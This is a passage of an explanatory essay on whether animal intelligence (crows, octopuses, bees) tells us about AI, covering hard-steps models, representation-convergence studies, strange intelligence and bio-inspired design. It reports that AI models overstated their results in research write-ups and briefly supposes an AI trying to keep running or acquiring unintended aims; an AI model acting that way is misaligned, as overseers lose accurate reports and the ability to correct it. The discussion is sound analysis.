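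The first lineage to make a breakthrough may also stop others from repeating it, by outcompeting them or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done this. If so, the absence of other species like us is weak evidence about how difficult the step was. They say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

Watson accepts that environmental changes caused long delays and includes them in the model. If the delays total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson still counts the human combination of traits as a hard step, because there seems to be no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Given the oxygen estimates, 400 million would be safer, but the objection still applies. Low oxygen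 can explain why no technological species appeared before then, but not why none appeared among the dinosaurs. Those who doubt that this step was hard could reply that brains also needed a long series of easy improvements, each of which took time.

The dispute over hard steps has little bearing on the intelligence of crows and octopuses. Mills and colleagues compiled the hard steps proposed in eight earlier publications. All eight listed humans or human intelligence, but only one listed animal intelligence.

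Astronomers may be able to test part of the model by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life to be extremely rare, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen alone wouldn't settle the question, since it can also form without life. Finding it together with methane would be much stronger evidence of life, because the two gases react with each other and something would have to keep replacing them. Such a discovery would count against photosynthesis being a hard step, but it wouldn't be evidence about the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence. Astronomers would need to find signs of technology to test that step.

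### What the argument is for now

Engineers have built highly capable AI, so we no longer need evidence from crows or octopuses to show that they can. They did it without simulating animal evolution, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom had allowed for. But we can't infer from their success whether human intelligence was hard to evolve, because they had methods that evolution lacks and a vast written record from a species that already had language.

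The argument is still useful for estimating how common intelligence is elsewhere. Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents lifeless planets from giving rise to civilisations that spread across the galaxy. It might lie in our past, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or in our future, if civilisations usually destroy themselves or can't travel between stars. Evidence that crow-level intelligence is easy to evolve removes one possible barrier from our past, and so makes a barrier in our future slightly more likely. The effect is small because the origin of life, complex cells and human language are all still possible barriers in our past. We also may not need a filter to explain why we haven't found other civilisations. Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence aren't puzzled by their lack of success, because they have searched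 so little of the space of possible signals.

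## What the animal cases imply for artificial intelligence

Crows solve many of the problems that apes solve, and parts of their brains work much as an ape's do, so AI systems that face the same tasks as animals might arrive at similar solutions. But octopuses, which have soft bodies and slow nerves, control their arms very differently from the way primates control their hands. AI systems built under different limits might likewise develop unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses. Knowing which limits an AI system shares with animals therefore helps us know what to expect from it.

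### Which limits machines share with animals

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thought to three limits. People have little time to learn, only one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into anyone else's. The same limits apply to other animals, but often not to machines.

| Limit | Animals | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
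| Energy | Must find and carry their own fuel | Draw on the power grid, at a cost |
| Size | Must fit a brain into a body that can move | Can fill a building, but chips and the links between them are expensive |
| Training data | What one animal meets in its life, plus what evolution built in | Far more text than anyone could read, but little data on some subjects |
| Lifetime | About 8 days of foraging for a bumblebee, over 40 years for an ape | No natural lifespan |
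| Copying | Offspring inherit genes but not memories | Engineers can copy everything a system has learned |
| Communication | Signals, imitation and, in humans, language | Can share data directly, though different systems often exchange text |
| Body | Always have one and depend on it | Usually none, except in robots |

A short life forces an animal to learn from few examples. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't survive to see them all. Griffiths estimates that a person has, at most, well under a million hours of experience to learn from. A bumblebee that forages for eight days has less than 200 hours. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for a full million hours would hear 9 billion words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is at least 30 times as much.

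Animals make up for scarce data with inductive bias, which means anything other than data that influences what a learner concludes. A newborn gazelle can run soon after birth because evolution has already done most of the work. Engineers can imitate this with a technique called metalearning. An inner loop learns each task from a little data, as an animal does in its lifetime, and an outer loop adjusts the starting point, as evolution does. In one popular version, *θ* is the starting setting of the network and *φ* is its setting after one step of learning:

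*φ* = *θ* − *α* × (slope of the error at *θ*)

Here *α* controls the size of the step. The outer loop searches for the *θ* that gives the lowest total error across many tasks after that step. Suppose the network has a single setting, the error is the squared distance from the right value, and one step takes it halfway there. The right value is 2 for one task and 4 for another. A network that starts at 0 moves to 1 for the first task and 2 for the second, leaving errors of 1 and 4. The best starting point is 3, which is right for neither task but close to both. From there, the network moves to 2.5 or 3.5, leaving an error of 0.25 on each task.

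Most AI developers collect more data instead of building in good biases, because this is often easier. But data is still scarce in fields such as cosmology, and for software that has to adapt quickly to a new user.

Limited computation forces animals to choose what to process. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, cite an estimate that a person would need a brain about ten times larger to see the whole visual field as sharply as its centre. Limited computation also leads people to divide hard problems into parts, which Griffiths illustrates with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet and has subgoals, such as completing one side.

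Griffiths describes this as a problem of choosing how much to think, where the best choice maximises:

expected value of the resulting decision − cost of the thinking

The main drawback of extra computation for a *Portia* spider is that its prey has more time to move away, whereas an AI company needs more chips and electricity. More computation doesn't remove the trade-off, but it lets a machine use solutions that no animal could.

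Limited communication may explain why humans need teaching, language and written records. An octopus's knowledge is lost when it dies, whereas engineers can give a thousand copies of an AI system whatever one copy learned. Communication becomes limited again when AI systems with different internal codes have to cooperate, because they can't simply exchange memories.

According to Griffiths, a space probe might face all three limits because it has to act alone, with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. If the argument is right, such a probe should think more like an animal than a chatbot does. That is plausible, but showing that subgoals are useful when computation is scarce doesn't prove that scarcity is why people have them.

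### Do AI systems come to represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one way of representing the world. This is the best-known claim that AI systems are becoming alike. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like two shadows of the same world, and a good enough network might work out what that world is like from either.

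A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which points lie close together. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 nearest other pictures in a vision model, then the 10 nearest captions in a language model:

alignment = average share of the 10 neighbours that both models have in common

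Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models, but the alignment score reached only 0.16, meaning the models agreed on about 1.6 neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. The first reason resembles the argument from camera eyes, where the laws of optics leave few good designs.

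Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two things tend to occur together. The best such network makes the similarity between *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to:

log [chance of *a* and *b* together / (chance of *a* × chance of *b*)]

Suppose that cows appear in 10% of scenes, grass in 40% and both together in 8%. If cows and grass appeared independently, they would be together in only 4% of scenes. They appear together twice as often as they would by chance, so the network puts them close together. If scenes and descriptions matched one to one, cows and grass would appear together equally often in text and in pictures, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

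The proof doesn't apply directly to real data, because real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture can fully express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that on several common measures, networks that represent each input with more numbers look more alike even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, so deeper networks have many more chances of a lucky match.

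To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then counted only the similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. The convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across models, but the distances between them differed.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. More capable models generally shared more links, but the trend faded when the links also had to be similar in length. The models seem to agree more on which items belong together than on how similar those items are.

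In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement on neighbours is shallow. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because the collection has nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. For one pair of models, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed far more alike under the same test.

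The agreement between text and images held steady when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Another of the team's results fits this explanation less well. In a test across all images, text and vision models agreed 51 to 58% as well as pairs of vision models did, but this rose to 77 to 85% within single categories, where details should matter most.

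Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. As newer language models got better at reasoning tests, their alignment with vision models levelled off, but the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

An experiment that changed what a model does provides better evidence for convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took thousands of words and found, for each one, the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's. A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so it works only if the directions form a similar pattern in both models.

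Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, leaving out "dog" and "elephant". They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a second model's processing of a photograph of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. The method also worked, in both directions, between language models and image classifiers that had never received text.

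This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the borrowed direction had the predicted effect. It doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, since the difference between a dog and an elephant is coarse. The result is harder to reconcile with the finding that distances match poorly, because a rotation preserves distances. But Murphy and Brostow compared directions that affect a model's output rather than the positions of its inputs, and a rough match may be enough to turn a dog into an elephant.

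### Shared data as a kind of shared ancestry

Before biologists call a similarity convergent, they have to rule out inheritance. AI researchers have a comparable problem because large models learn from overlapping internet data, many have the same basic architecture, and their developers want many of the same abilities. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect models to agree on broad categories from overlapping data alone. The image classifiers in Murphy and Brostow's experiment had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people chose, so they could have picked up human concepts from the labels.

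Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. Researchers often try to build AI that reasons like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Huh and colleagues found that colour words in text and coloured pixels in photographs both lead to roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. This match may reflect human vision rather than a discovery about the world, because people wrote the text and ordinary cameras record colour in three bands chosen to suit human eyes. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so a network trained on pictures from a camera that records the colours bees see might arrange colours differently.

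Bosch and colleagues argue that systems become alike where their limits and tasks overlap, an explanation that doesn't require a single best representation. They use the biological term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. Nearly every animal needs to detect solid obstacles, whether by sight, touch or echoes, but only some need to sense the Earth's magnetic field. Giving a bee a bigger brain and more experience wouldn't make it see the world as a human does.

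The idea that minds are similar where they face the same limits fits the animal evidence better than the idea that all capable minds converge. It is also harder to refute, because after finding a similarity, researchers can nearly always name a shared limit that would explain it. To test the idea, they would have to predict from the limits alone which systems will agree, and about what.

If networks and brains were converging on the same representation, better networks should match brains more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined how well vision models predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Predictions improved as the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose to about 70%, then worsened as accuracy rose further. The team found a similar reversal when it tested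 hundreds of models against other recordings. The most accurate models also relied on things that people mostly ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better vision models are more like one another and more like the human visual cortex. That study used brain scans, which combine the activity of many neurons, whereas Linsley and colleagues used recordings from neurons. Scans might detect agreement about broad categories and miss disagreement about details. But the studies also differ in species, models and pictures.

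Linsley and colleagues partly reversed the decline by training networks to use the parts of a picture that people consider important. These networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons better. This supports the view that similarity depends on what a system has to do, and doesn't simply increase with ability.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A system can behave in familiar ways but produce that behaviour by strange means. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs are, but they have bodies and need to find food and mates. AI has no such needs, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel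 consider it the strangest intelligence people have encountered.

On one account, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so on this account AI can't climb a single scale from animal level through human level to something higher. Hoffmann (2022), in *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism*, likewise uses octopuses and machine learning to argue against treating humans as the standard for intelligence.

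This affects how to interpret tests of AI. Engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier labels it completely wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments in which classifiers turned out to be responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see, contrary to some critics' claim that the errors proved the classifiers had learned nothing real. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans are unintelligent. A high score can also mislead. People who do well on an IQ test may have other abilities too, but there is no guarantee that an AI with a good score does.

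Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that AI's abilities will be uneven, but every animal's are too, and their account doesn't predict where AI will be weak. Griffiths's approach makes the more specific prediction that people will find the solutions of a system with abundant computation hard to follow, because such a system has less need for subgoals. Go experts have in fact called some AI play alien because they couldn't tell what particular moves were for.

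Language models have at least partly avoided a weakness one might expect in systems trained on vast amounts of data, which is difficulty learning from a few examples. GPT-3's developers found that, after its training, it could pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples. The data had apparently given it some of the inductive bias that animals get from evolution, so knowing a system's limits isn't always enough to predict its abilities.

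### Why language models are a hard case

If a language model reasons like a person on a test, this is weak evidence that intelligence has to work that way, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the test, the correct answers and the reasoning of thousands of people who solved similar problems. A crow that passes a test designed for chimpanzees can't have learned from such text. The model's similarity to people is closer to inheritance than to convergence, although the model inherits the products of human thought and not the brain that made them.

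Differences are more informative, because human text can't easily explain why a model is much better or worse than people at something. The results from late 2026 are uneven. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released the same month. This problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

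A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

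A person who could prove VP ≠ VNP might not be able to invent a training method either, so this contrast isn't strange in itself. The proofs and the failures may also have come from different models. But most people would expect someone who can solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for over 40 years to describe their own experiments accurately.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions that a computer can check step by step, but testing a training method requires costly experiments with noisy results. If so, the models struggled where, like animals, they had to learn from scarce experience. Inventiveness of this kind is also hard to measure. Epoch AI reported that two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their improvement could reflect knowledge as much as inventiveness.

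### Designs borrowed from animals

Engineers built the systems behind these proofs without copying crows or octopuses. Animal designs are more likely to help engineers build machines that share an animal's limits, such as robots.

Leaving the details of movement to the arms suits an octopus because its nerves are slow. A signal takes almost a tenth of a second to travel 25 centimetres in an octopus, but only about a billionth of a second in a wire. A soft robot arm can bend in as many ways as an octopus arm, but its wiring avoids this delay. Local control could still save wiring, reduce the work of a central computer, or keep an arm working when its connection fails.

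The success of an octopus-inspired robot wouldn't necessarily show that the octopus's own design is good, because many of these robots lack the overlapping nerves of a real arm. The fairest test would be to run the same robot arm under local and then central control and compare its speed, accuracy and cost. The octopus is a poor model for teams of AI agents because each agent can solve problems by itself, whereas an octopus's learning seems to happen mainly in its brain rather than its arms.

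In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue that the way to build human-like AI is to simulate nature. They reason from convergent evolution that artificial agents will develop animal-like abilities if they face the problems that animals face. Evolution slowly changes what animals find rewarding, while each animal quickly learns how to get it. Simulating both processes takes a lot of computation, so Abrantes and colleagues replaced the evolution of rewards with a fixed reward for the survival and spread of an agent's genes. Because relatives share genes, this reward gives an agent a reason to cooperate with its family, and more reason to help a sibling than a cousin.

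In two simple simulated worlds, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This shows that learning can be an efficient substitute for simulated evolution. But survival in a simple world may not require much intelligence, so the result doesn't show that animal-like worlds produce general problem solvers. Language models have since reached a high level in mathematics by learning from text, so simulating nature isn't necessary for every ability we associate with human intelligence.

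*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) proposes that engineers learn from living things in general, including those without brains. Among other principles, it recommends that a system's parts have some autonomy at every scale, that the system continually rebuild its abilities, and that it use the physical properties of its body. One example is a tadpole with an eye grafted onto its tail. The eye connects to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain, yet the tadpole can use it to learn.

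A robot that could adapt this well to a displaced sensor would be very useful. But the tadpole shows only that living tissue can do it. Showing that the same principles work in AI would require a working machine that outperforms conventional ones. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to develop AI of this kind.

### Goals and experience

Crows, octopuses and bees look for food and avoid danger because natural selection eliminated lineages that didn't. Much simpler animals do the same, so this behavior isn't a result of intelligence. AI systems have a different history, so the animal cases give no reason to expect that an intelligent AI will want to survive or dominate others, though they don't show that it won't. An AI might try to keep running because it can't finish a task otherwise, but that argument doesn't depend on evidence from animals.

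Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that an AI's makers impose its goals. Evolution gives a reason for caution about this claim, because a mind's goals can differ from what the process that shaped it selects for. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but the animals pursue food, safety and mates. Abrantes and colleagues note that the inner rewards behind these pursuits can become less useful for reproduction when the environment changes. Training might similarly give an AI aims that its makers didn't intend, and researchers need to study the AI to find out whether it has.

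The animal cases are an even poorer guide to whether AI has experiences. The argument that crows are conscious relies on what they share with us, including neurons, ancestors and brain activity similar to that linked to awareness in humans. AI has neither our neurons nor our ancestry. A language model can describe pain or the colour red, but it learned to do so from people's descriptions, so it might produce the same words whether or not it felt or saw anything.

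Similar processing is the most promising point of comparison. Murphy and Brostow mention a parallel between global workspace theory and the internal states that feed a language model's output, and Güntürkün has drawn a similar one for the crow's NCL. Someone who accepts the theory, and thinks that the material of a brain doesn't matter, could treat both parallels as evidence of consciousness. But studying crows and octopuses can't show whether the material matters, because both have brains made of neurons. It also can't show whether a more intelligent AI is more likely to be conscious. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even if intelligence and sentience go together in animals, they may not in AI.
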